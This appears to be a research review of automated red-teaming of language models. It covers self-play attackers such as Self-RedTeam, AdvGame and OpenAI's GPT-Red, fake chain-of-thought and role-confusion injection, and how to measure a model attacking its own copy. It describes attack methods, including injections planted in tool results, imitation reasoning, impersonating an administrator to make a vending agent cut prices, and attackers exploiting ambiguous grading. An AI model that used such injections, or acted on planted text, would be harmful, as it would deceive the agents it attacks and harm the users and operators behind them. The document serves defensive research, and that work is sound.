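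### Did separate weights cause the improvement?

These results compare whole systems. AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam not only in its weights but also in its rewards, judge, learning method, use of running averages and computing power. Each AdvGame run could use 16 Nvidia H200 chips for up to 48 hours, or 768 chip-hours, while Self-RedTeam's runs took four of the same chips for two to four hours.

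One version of AdvGame comes closer to a fair comparison with Self-RedTeam because it gives each reply a single score and uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method similar to Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues say the main remaining differences are the separate weights and the new rewards.

| Qwen defender | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8% | 41.1% |
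| AdvGame with single scores and GRPO | Separate | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame with pairs and DPO | Separate | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Self-RedTeam and the full AdvGame differ by 12 points on HarmBench, but about 10 of those points are the difference between the simpler and full versions of AdvGame, which both have separate weights. On WildJailbreak, the larger drop, nearly 19 points, comes with the change from Self-RedTeam to the simpler AdvGame. Separate weights could have contributed to that drop, as could the new rewards, the larger judge or the longer training.

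Other parts of the system mattered. Without the running averages, AdvGame's success rates rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's. With a judge that scored replies one at a time, they were 14.1% and 30.8%.

Paulus and colleagues also kept the attacker fixed, apart from teaching it the required format. The rates rose by 0.4 points on HarmBench, from 4.7% to 5.1%, and by 8.1 points on WildJailbreak, from 8.5% to 16.6%. If the main benefit of separate weights is a better attacker, these increases are a rough ceiling on that benefit in AdvGame, because they are the whole gain from letting the attacker learn. Sharing weights might still harm the defender directly, which this experiment could not detect.

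The paper concludes from its experiments that training a separate attacker, without shared weights, is one of the critical choices. The experiments support training the attacker, but they do not test whether it needs separate weights. Wen and colleagues' work on MAGIC does not settle this either, because their tests removed the attacker or stopped it from learning. Without an attacker that adapted, the defender tended to become too cautious with harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

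Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by training shared and separate versions within one system. The shared version led by 1.1 to 1.9 points, even without its memory of past failures. This is only mild evidence against the entanglement objection, because the two versions may not have had equal amounts of training.

A cleaner experiment would keep the starting model, rewards, judge and number of updates per role the same, and change only whether the two roles share weights. It would then test the defender from each setup against attackers that took no part in the training.

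### The case for one model

Self-RedTeam partly addresses entanglement and leakage by using separate instructions and normalisation for each role. Even Llama became a safer defender, although it often refused to play the attacker. These gains show that shared weights can work, though they may perform worse than two separate models with the same resources.

The stronger argument against separate weights is that a second model takes more memory, or forces the program to keep moving weights on and off the chips. Liu and colleagues also report moving from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate or other main settings, whereas Paulus and colleagues describe extensive tuning. A university laboratory might choose shared weights for these reasons alone.

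But developers no longer need two full models to separate the roles. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) freezes one model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each role. The adapters take little memory, and updating the attacker can't alter the defender because the shared weights never change. The method builds on Self-RedTeam, two of whose researchers took part in this work, and on Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, another 2026 method. In multi-turn training on three recent open models, the attackers became more effective and the defenders more robust, including on goals absent from the training.

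Separate weights do not guarantee varied attacks, either. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker has its own adapter and trains in alternation with the defender, but its attacks became less diverse. Two techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem.

### Starting as copies and then diverging

Liu and colleagues' argument about blind spots is an argument for a common starting point, which AdvGame's Qwen attacker and defender also have. The two are exact copies until the first update. After that, each learns only from its own preference pairs, although the DPO formula discourages both from moving far from the original model.

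In Self-RedTeam, the attacker always has the defender's current weights, including whatever the defender has just learned to resist. In AdvGame, the attacker starts with an earlier defender's weights and then trains against later versions. If sharing weights helps a model predict its copy's replies, AdvGame's attacker should gradually lose that advantage as the defender changes, and would have to compensate by learning from the replies. Paulus and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

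AdvGame's Llama attacker and defender were never exact copies, because the attacker began with its refusals removed. It would therefore produce attacks from the start, but it lacked the training it had to defeat, so it may have been worse at predicting what the defender would refuse.

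## GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker built from its own model

OpenAI built GPT-Red from a commercial model, much as AdvGame's Qwen attacker and defender started as copies of a small open one. It took the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained them to attack past OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 itself. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next release, GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 production model, which makes it the largest published safety training run of this kind.

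Most of the training was on prompt injection, and the targets were often agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out a task.

### One round of training

The attacker controls only a small part of what the defender reads. In an indirect injection, that part is a single tool response or a few unprotected files, such as a search result, the body of an email or a downloaded report. Wallace and colleagues made most of these exercises from OpenAI's ordinary training tasks by pausing the defender partway through and letting the attacker edit what the defender would read next.

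A round runs as follows:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside server. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender through a query tool.
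4. The attacker submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
5. Automatic checks, some of them ordinary programs and some language models, decide whether the attack kept to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
6. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
7. Each side receives its reward, and reinforcement learning updates both.

The rules might limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of a real tool's output. Without them, the attacker could learn to win by editing things that no outsider could reach.

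In an indirect injection, the attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. The rewards are not zero-sum, because neither model earns one if the defender just gets confused and abandons the task. Paulus and colleagues objected that zero-sum rewards encourage the attacker to produce gibberish, and this design removes that incentive.

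That objection applies more strongly to direct injections. The defender has a rule to follow, such as never revealing a PIN, and a program checks whether it broke the rule. The rewards are often symmetrical, and in some tasks the attacker can win by causing any violation. One attacker asked for a data structure nested so deeply that the defender was likely to get the brackets wrong and break a formatting rule. Another asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a breach of a ban on symbols. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting ambiguous cases like the second as a common trick. Such tricks count as successes, but learning to resist them hardly makes a defender more secure.

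For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or a similar task. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

The query tool can return the defender's replies, token probabilities and full record of actions, as well as comments from judges. The attacker also has a terminal, so it can write a program that tests many variants at once. In one case, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by narrowing the possibilities with each query. If each query at least halved the possibilities, 14 queries would be enough to find any four-digit PIN. Having the defender's weights would not have helped, because the PIN was only in the defender's instructions.

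### Smaller experiments with a different attacker

Wallace and colleagues tested parts of the design in smaller experiments, separate from the GPT-Red run. The attacker was an internal helpful-only model. In the self-play experiments, the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The goals came from IH-Challenge, a set of direct injections.

In one of these experiments, where the attacker's weights were fixed, refining an attack worked better than making independent attempts. In the self-play experiments, where both models learned, the attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the defender's instructions and later moved to more complex attacks.

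The researchers also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with fixed weights, the same kind of attacker with the query tool, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on tests kept out of training. Self-RedTeam did not include this comparison. The attacker and defender were different models, so the benefit of a learning attacker did not depend on shared weights.

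Wallace and colleagues then set saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every defender, so adapting to the latest defender had not made them forget how to beat the others. When only the attacker learned, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but was worse against others and more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

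### Why one defender was not enough

In preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks (mode collapse), even though the defender was learning too. Liu and colleagues had more success with a single learning defender in Self-RedTeam, perhaps because their attacker had to rewrite thousands of different seed requests.

OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. A single attack is unlikely to beat all of them, so the attacker does better if it probes each defender for its particular weaknesses.

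An early GPT-Red run used nine defenders with frozen weights. At the end, Wallace and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, even though many of the models presumably had much in common. The researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to study its opponent's behaviour and adapt to it.

The same attacker produced different attacks for different defenders, which suggests that it relied more on their replies than on built-in knowledge of one model. This does not measure the same-model effect, though, because an attack refined on one defender should work best on that defender whichever model wrote it, as happened with PAIR's prompts. Wallace and colleagues also do not report whether the attacker did better against defenders whose weights were closer to its own.

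Adding defenders reduced the collapse, even though the attacker's weights were related to theirs in the same way as before. The collapse therefore seems to depend more on the number and variety of opponents than on whether the attacker is a copy of one of them.

### Attacks that resemble the target's own reasoning

An early version of GPT-Red learned an attack that has an obvious connection to shared weights. It planted text that read like a reasoning model's written thinking, citing an invented policy and drawing a conclusion that the policy seemed to require. Reasoning models are trained to act on the conclusions of their written thinking, so the defender acts on the planted conclusion as if it had reached it itself. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain-of-thought attack and say it works reliably on a wide range of models.

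Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) discovered the attack independently and offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A model receives everything as one stream of text. Special markers divide the stream into roles, such as the user's messages, the results of tools and the model's own reasoning, and each role has a different level of authority. Ye and colleagues argue that models identify a role mainly by how the text sounds and rely little on the markers. They call this role confusion.

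To test the idea, they put identical passages from the web inside different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation with an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. On average, the classifier assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as coming from the user.

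Ye and colleagues also had a language model write imitation reasoning for 313 harmful requests and tested it on six OpenAI models. Ordinary jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. The imitation reasoning succeeded on 17–52% of requests against three GPT-5 models and on more than 80% against o4-mini and two open models.

Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%). Style mattered much more than the quality of the argument. When another model rephrased the imitations to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

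The explanation also applies to ordinary injections disguised as instructions from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injections that the classifier rated least like a user's text succeeded 2% of the time, while those it rated most like a user's text succeeded 70% of the time.

If style matters this much, a copy of the target should have an advantage because it already writes in the target's style, though that advantage seems easy to match. The model that wrote Ye and colleagues' imitations needed only a few examples of the target's reasoning and succeeded in one attempt without feedback.

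GPT-Red's training suggests that a copy does not automatically exploit its advantage. GPT-Red started with GPT-5.5's weights, and so presumably with its style of reasoning. But early in training it wrote simple commands to disregard previous instructions, and it imitated GPT-5.5's reasoning only later. It could probably have written these imitations from the start, but it had to learn that they worked.

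The attack's wide reach is another reason to doubt that it depends on an exact match. But all six models in Ye and colleagues' test came from OpenAI, so their styles may be similar, and an attacker from the same family could still imitate them more easily than an outside model could.

### GPT-Red, GPT-5.5 and human red-teamers

To test GPT-Red, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which people had attacked GPT-5.1 and other models. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

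GPT-5.5, with only a prompt and a single attack, did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's starting weights were therefore good enough to match people, and its lead over them came from feedback and training.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at every kind of red-teaming, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would never generate. The competition could not measure this ability because its scenarios were fixed in advance.

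Another test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could move between the tasks and apply what it learned on one to the next. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. It had incomplete knowledge of the model behind the agent, so the attack did not require telling GPT-Red that the two models were related.

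None of these targets was GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from. OpenAI announced that GPT-Red can break nearly every model it trained against, up to and including GPT-5.5. But it broke older models more easily. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from its training on other GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red also attacked each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, and its success rate fell with every release. GPT-5.5 was therefore harder to break than the models before it. This suggests that being built from GPT-5.5 did not give GPT-Red a large advantage against that model, since such an advantage should have made GPT-5.5 unusually easy to break for its place in the series. The general improvement in robustness could still hide a small advantage.

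GPT-Red had also changed a great deal by then, so its results are weak evidence about exact copies. A better test would have had GPT-5.5, with its original weights, attack both itself and other models of similar robustness.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6 with reinforcement learning. GPT-Red has separate weights, so OpenAI was able to keep it inside the company. Earlier versions of the attacker had already helped train previous releases, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

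GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red well. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could query the model freely and OpenAI had turned off the model's other safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of direct injections. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, except one that OpenAI considers a grading error. However, those attacks were replayed from recordings, so the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them to the new model.

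GPT-5.6 was less resistant to attacks that differed more from those in its training. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the less successful half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area of use and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and as many as 89% in one. The training evidently generalized, but it did not protect the model against every unfamiliar attack.

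The most striking improvement was against attacks that use imitated reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But several releases came between the two models, and OpenAI trained some of them with earlier versions of GPT-Red. The comparison omits GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives results for more models in the series. The table lists the share of known injection attacks that each model resisted. Connectors are links to services such as email and calendars.

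| Model | Attacks through connectors | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.5 already had a perfect score on the easier test, so GPT-5.6 could not improve on it. On the harder test, Sol's resistance rate was 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, but without a score for GPT-5.5 it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the finished GPT-Red.

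It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 learned to recognise where text came from or only to recognise familiar attacks, a distinction drawn by Ye and colleagues. Only a model that recognises the source would be safe against new wording, and they argue that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks. A model that becomes suspicious of anything resembling reasoning may also start to distrust its own reasoning.

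OpenAI took the imitated-reasoning attacks in its test from a training run that specialised in them, so a high score could reflect either ability. In several of the published examples, GPT-5.6's reasoning identifies the planted text as malicious and the model ignores it, which also fits either explanation. Its results on agentic coding, which its injection training did not include, are some evidence that it did more than memorise. Applying a classifier like Ye and colleagues' to GPT-5.6's internal activity would be a more direct test, but would need OpenAI's cooperation.

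A model can also resist more attacks by refusing more requests. OpenAI says it checked for this and found no loss of ordinary capability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

Wallace and colleagues hope for a self-reinforcing cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If an attack succeeds 0.05% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is 1.6%. OpenAI can keep older models among the defenders to provide more successes, but the attacker may then learn methods that the newest model already resists.

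Building every attacker from the previous OpenAI model could also weaken the cycle, because each successor's training might not include kinds of attack that this family of models rarely produces.

### Tests beyond GPT-Red's own attacks

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from OpenAI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the company's updated figures for indirect injection and says independent testing is still needed to show how well they apply elsewhere.

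*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a different prompt-injection benchmark. The quoted passage appears to come from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so it is outside evidence but not neutral. The last column gives the rate of at least one success within 15 attempts.

| Model | Attack success in OpenAI's indirect tests | Attack success in the benchmark that Schneier quotes |
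|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 2.0% |

Sol was barely harder to break than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked in the opposite order from OpenAI's tests, where Luna was the most robust by a small margin. Here it was by far the least robust. Training on GPT-Red's attacks may have protected all three models against similar attacks, while their resistance to other attacks depended on something else, perhaps their size. This is uncertain because the two tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, but the results are what one would expect if GPT-Red misses kinds of attack that other attackers find.

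The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that even at a success rate of about 3.8%, many attacks will get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. But the chance of breaking any particular system may grow more slowly than this suggests. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, fifteen of them would succeed at least once in about 38% of cases, nearly twice the rate actually measured. The successes were probably concentrated in the scenarios where Sol was weakest.

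Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's preview system card reports that Sol performed much like GPT-5.5 in a test with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. The company considers the test unfinished and the results only a rough guide, but they are consistent with GPT-Red having helped mainly against the attacks it was trained on most. Self-RedTeam was also weakest against multi-turn attacks.

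OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for the versions in ChatGPT, again found that they resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent models. Besides using GPT-Red, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time before the preview on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, including in longer conversations. It tested Astra with its latest internal red-teaming models and credits new training techniques for the improvement, but its summary gives no success rates. It is unclear whether a descendant of GPT-Red contributed.

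Other laboratories also use automated attackers. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's earlier use of them to defend Gemini against indirect injections. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a system called Shade. According to the blog SuperAlign, a single attack on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. None of 200 attempts succeeded against an agent limited to coding in a terminal, so the model's robustness depended heavily on its task.

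## Comparing attacks on the same model with attacks on other models

To isolate the same-model effect, researchers need at least two models, each attacking itself and the other under the same conditions. With two models, this gives four success rates.

### The calculation

Let A→B stand for the percentage of goals on which model A breaks model B. The same-model effect, S, is

S = ½ × (A→A + B→B − A→B − B→A)

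In words, it is the average success rate of the two self-attacks minus that of the two attacks on the other model. Each model attacks once and defends once in each average. If a stronger attacker raises the success rate by the same number of points against every target, and a weaker target raises it by the same number for every attacker, these effects cancel, leaving only the effect specific to attacking a copy.

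Here is an invented example:

| Attacker | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% |

Both A and B do 20 points better against A than against B, so A is the easier target. A is also the better attacker, by 10 points against both targets. A's better result against itself therefore doesn't show insight into its own weaknesses, and the formula gives ½ × (60 + 30 − 40 − 50) = 0.

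Now suppose A breaks itself on only 40% of goals and the other rates stay the same. S falls to −10 points. A does no better against itself than against B, even though A is much easier for B to break. This would be a sign of blindness, because A misses weaknesses in its copy that B exploits.

With only two models, the −10 could have other explanations. It is an average, so A might lose 20 points when it attacks itself while B loses none, or each might lose 10. Neither model may be blind to its own weaknesses, and B's style of attack may happen to work well on A.

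A third model, C, helps to separate these cases, and it only has to serve as a target. The effect for A alone is

(A→A − B→A) − (A→C − B→C)

This takes A's lead over B when both attack A, and subtracts A's lead over B when both attack C.

In every test, the attacker must also be able to learn from its actual target. The formula gives the 18-point "self-jailbreak effect" for IRIS, but that experiment did not meet this condition.

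### Sources of error

Rates near 0% or 100% distort the result because they leave little room for attackers to differ. Suppose B jailbreaks itself on 20% of goals (odds of 1 to 4) and A jailbreaks B on 50% (1 to 1). A is the easier target, and B jailbreaks it on 80% of goals (4 to 1), while A jailbreaks itself on 94% (16 to 1). A has four times B's odds of success against both targets, so it has no special difficulty attacking itself. The formula still gives −8 points, because A could exceed B's 80% by at most 20 points.

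Replacing each rate p with the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), removes this distortion and makes S zero. But attackers' advantages may not actually multiply the odds, so a convincing effect should appear in both the raw rates and the log-odds.

Attackers that refuse cause a different error. Suppose that, in the first invented example, A refuses to write attacks for a random half of the goals. Its success rates fall to 30% against itself and 20% against B, and S becomes −5 points. A now seems to miss some of its own weaknesses, although only its refusal rate has changed.

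The goals that A refused to write attacks for are probably also the ones it refuses most firmly as a target. Researchers who exclude these goals would need to do so in all four tests, because excluding them from A's results alone would make its self-attacks look too successful.

Red-TTT, which updates the attacker's weights during an attack, shows that an attacker's refusals can hide a target's weakness. For a goal that involved writing a death threat, Hu and colleagues found that the attacker's best outputs in the first several rounds were its own refusals. Once the updates had moved it away from refusing, it broke the target in the eighth round, with eight attempts per round. An attacker with the same starting weights and no updates failed all 120 times, a result that on its own might have been credited to the target's safeguards.

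If the judge also takes part in the test, its bias cancels out as long as it is constant. For example, adding five points to every result against A, or to every result for A's attacks, doesn't change S. But judges' errors tend to scale with the success rate. If the judge in the first example misses half of the real successes against A and none of those against B, S becomes −2.5 points. Subtraction also can't remove a bias that appears only when A attacks A, for example because the judge is more lenient when both sides of a conversation sound like its own writing.

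Hu and colleagues found that changing the judge can affect the results for some targets more than others. They first scored attacks with HarmBench's classifier and a check for stock refusal phrases. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the same replies using the classifier's instructions.

| Target | HarmBench's classifier | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.5% |
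| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.0% | 35.5% |

The classifier rated gpt-oss-20b as slightly easier to break than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Gemini rated it as far harder. Training may explain part of the drop in success rate under Gemini, because the attacker's reward included the classifier's score and the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. But the success rate of an attacker without updates also fell against gpt-oss-20b, from 27.5% to 3.5%. Because judging errors vary this much between target models, a same-model effect of a few points could come entirely from the judge.

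### When one model is more capable

Differences in capability can also be mistaken for an effect of attacking the same model. Panfilov and colleagues studied more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with models from many families and of many sizes, in which the attackers imitated human red-teamers. They derived a curve that predicts the success rate against a given target from the capability gap between attacker and target.

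The gap can affect S because that curve is not a straight line. Success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, so the weaker model can lose much more against the stronger one than the stronger one gains against it. If the curve were straight, the loss and gain would be equal and the gap would not affect S.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any attacker breaks an equally capable target on 60% of goals, a weaker target on 70% and a stronger one on 20%. Two models of unequal capability would each break themselves on 60%, and S would be ½ × (60 + 60 − 70 − 20) = 15 points. The self-attacks look more effective only because the weaker model succeeds so rarely against the stronger one.

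Researchers can avoid this by comparing models of similar capability from different developers. For each target, they could also fit the curve to the results of unrelated attackers and compare the success rate it predicts at a capability gap of zero with the copy's actual rate. A copy that did better than predicted would have some advantage beyond its capability.

The three trends that Panfilov and colleagues report provide a baseline for measuring the same-model effect, but they do not show whether it exists, because they do not distinguish a copy of the target from an equally capable different model. One trend is that attack success correlated with the attacker's score on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning. Knowledge of how people think and persuade each other might help an attacker against any target, including a copy of itself. But this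 is only a correlation, and models that do well in social science tend to do well in other subjects too.

### Gemini and Claude against two neutral targets

J2 has the most complete published table for comparing attacks on the same model with attacks on other models. In that table, the same-model effect for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is zero, give or take about five points. Self-attack has a slight advantage, with 11% higher odds of success, but the data are compatible with anything from 25% lower odds to 65% higher odds.

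An average of zero could hide an advantage for one model and a disadvantage for the other. Kritz and colleagues also ran both attackers against GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which were only targets in this test, so we can estimate the effect for each attacker separately. Gemini broke Llama on 96.5% of the 200 goals, and Claude broke it on 93.5%. Against GPT-4o, Gemini succeeded on 93.0% and Claude on 91.0%. The paper does not calculate same-model effects, so the figures below come from applying the formulas above to its published rates.

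| Self-attack | Effect with GPT-4o as neutral target | Effect with Llama as neutral target | Change in odds, GPT-4o | Change in odds, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7.5 points | +6.5 points | × 1.75 | × 1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −7.5 points | −6.5 points | × 0.71 | × 1.03 |

In percentage points, Gemini seems to have an advantage when attacking itself, and Claude a disadvantage. This is probably because success rates can't exceed 100%. Gemini led Claude by 9.5 points against both Gemini and Claude, but it could not have led by that much against Llama, which Claude already broke on 93.5% of goals. Gemini's general lead therefore looks too small on neutral targets such as Llama, which makes its lead against itself look unusually large.

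On the odds scale, with Llama as the neutral target, most of Gemini's advantage disappears, and so does Claude's disadvantage. With GPT-4o as the target, some of the pattern remains, but the true value of Gemini's multiplier, estimated at 1.75, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.5. The table has too little data to show whether either model is unusual, and the two neutral targets were too easy to jailbreak to be very useful for comparison.

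Kritz and colleagues suggest that Claude was hard to break because of Anthropic's distinctive safety training. Safety training in the target lowers both attackers' success rates, so it does not by itself create a same-model effect.

The May version of the paper adds newer attackers, but Kritz and colleagues ran only the two older ones against Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro, where newer attackers would have been most useful for this comparison. They expected little from adding reasoning models because success rates were already so high. Against o4-mini, OpenAI's o3 was the best attacker, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because o3 was also the best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is from another developer, its lead against o4-mini may reflect its general strength as an attacker rather than the two models' kinship.

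### Four attackers and nine targets

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was both an attacker and a target. It and three other reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) each attacked all nine targets in ten-turn conversations.

The attackers received only instructions at the start, without the lengthy persuasion used in J2, and had no human help afterwards. Each conversation opened with a neutral greeting. The attackers' goals were 70 harmful requests in seven subjects, such as cybercrime and weapons, which Hagendorff and colleagues generated with Grok 3 and checked by hand. When they put the requests directly to the targets, no target reached the maximum harm score on more than 4.3% of them, so the attacks succeeded because of the conversations.

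Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for harm. An attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 5, which the researchers reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

| Model | Success as attacker | Success of others against it as target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | Not a target |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | Not a target |
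| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 71.4%, including its own attacks |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | Not a target |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not an attacker | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Not an attacker | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not an attacker | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | Not an attacker | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not an attacker | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Not an attacker | 2.9% |

The paper's confidence intervals match a sample of 70, one for each request, so an attacker's figure appears to be the share of requests on which it reached the maximum score against at least one target. A target's figure is likewise the share on which at least one attacker reached that score against it. These are not average success rates, so the overall rate of 97.1% means that at least one attacker reached the maximum score against at least one target on 68 of the 70 requests.

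Gemini's attacks succeeded against at least one target on 50 requests, and at least one attacker succeeded against Gemini on 50 requests. The two figures match by coincidence, and neither is Gemini's success rate against itself. Based on these totals, its attack on itself could have succeeded on any number of requests from 0 to 50.

Success rates for individual attacker-target pairs would allow an estimate of the effect for Gemini, using the other attackers and targets for comparison, but the estimate would be imprecise. With 70 requests and success rates near 50%, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points using one other attacker and one neutral target, and about 14 averaging over all the others.

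Gemini was one of the three judges, which adds to the uncertainty. The judges' agreement averaged 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeating the calculation without Gemini's scores would show whether they affected the result.

The attackers also differed in persistence. Gemini usually stopped after one success, often thanking the target, which kept some of its attacks from reaching the maximum score. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had jailbroken the target, raised ethical objections and withdrew. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, or became confused and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

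These habits affect an attacker's success for reasons unrelated to the weights it shares with a target. DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood its role in J2 but was the most successful attacker here, so J2's prompt probably caused the earlier failure.

Three of the attackers faced a target from their own developer. DeepSeek-R1 attacked DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 Mini attacked Grok 3, and Qwen3 235B attacked Qwen3 30B. DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest target and DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest attacker, so that pair would likely have a high success rate even if sharing a developer made no difference.

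### One attacker and several filters

Red-TTT, from October 2026, has much newer targets but does not test any model against a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues always used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker, and none of the four targets was a Qwen model.

Their closest test of whether an attacker does better against its own model family is an experiment with input filters, which are small models that block suspicious prompts before the target sees them. Against Llama 3 8B without a filter, the attacker succeeded on 77.5% of goals. The rate was 63.0% with Llama Guard 3, 62.0% with Google's ShieldGemma and 59.0% with Qwen3Guard, the filter from the attacker's own family. The attacker therefore did slightly worse against its own family's filter, but Qwen3Guard may be stricter than the others. Without a second attacker from another family, the experiment can't separate the filter's strictness from any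 effect of shared family.

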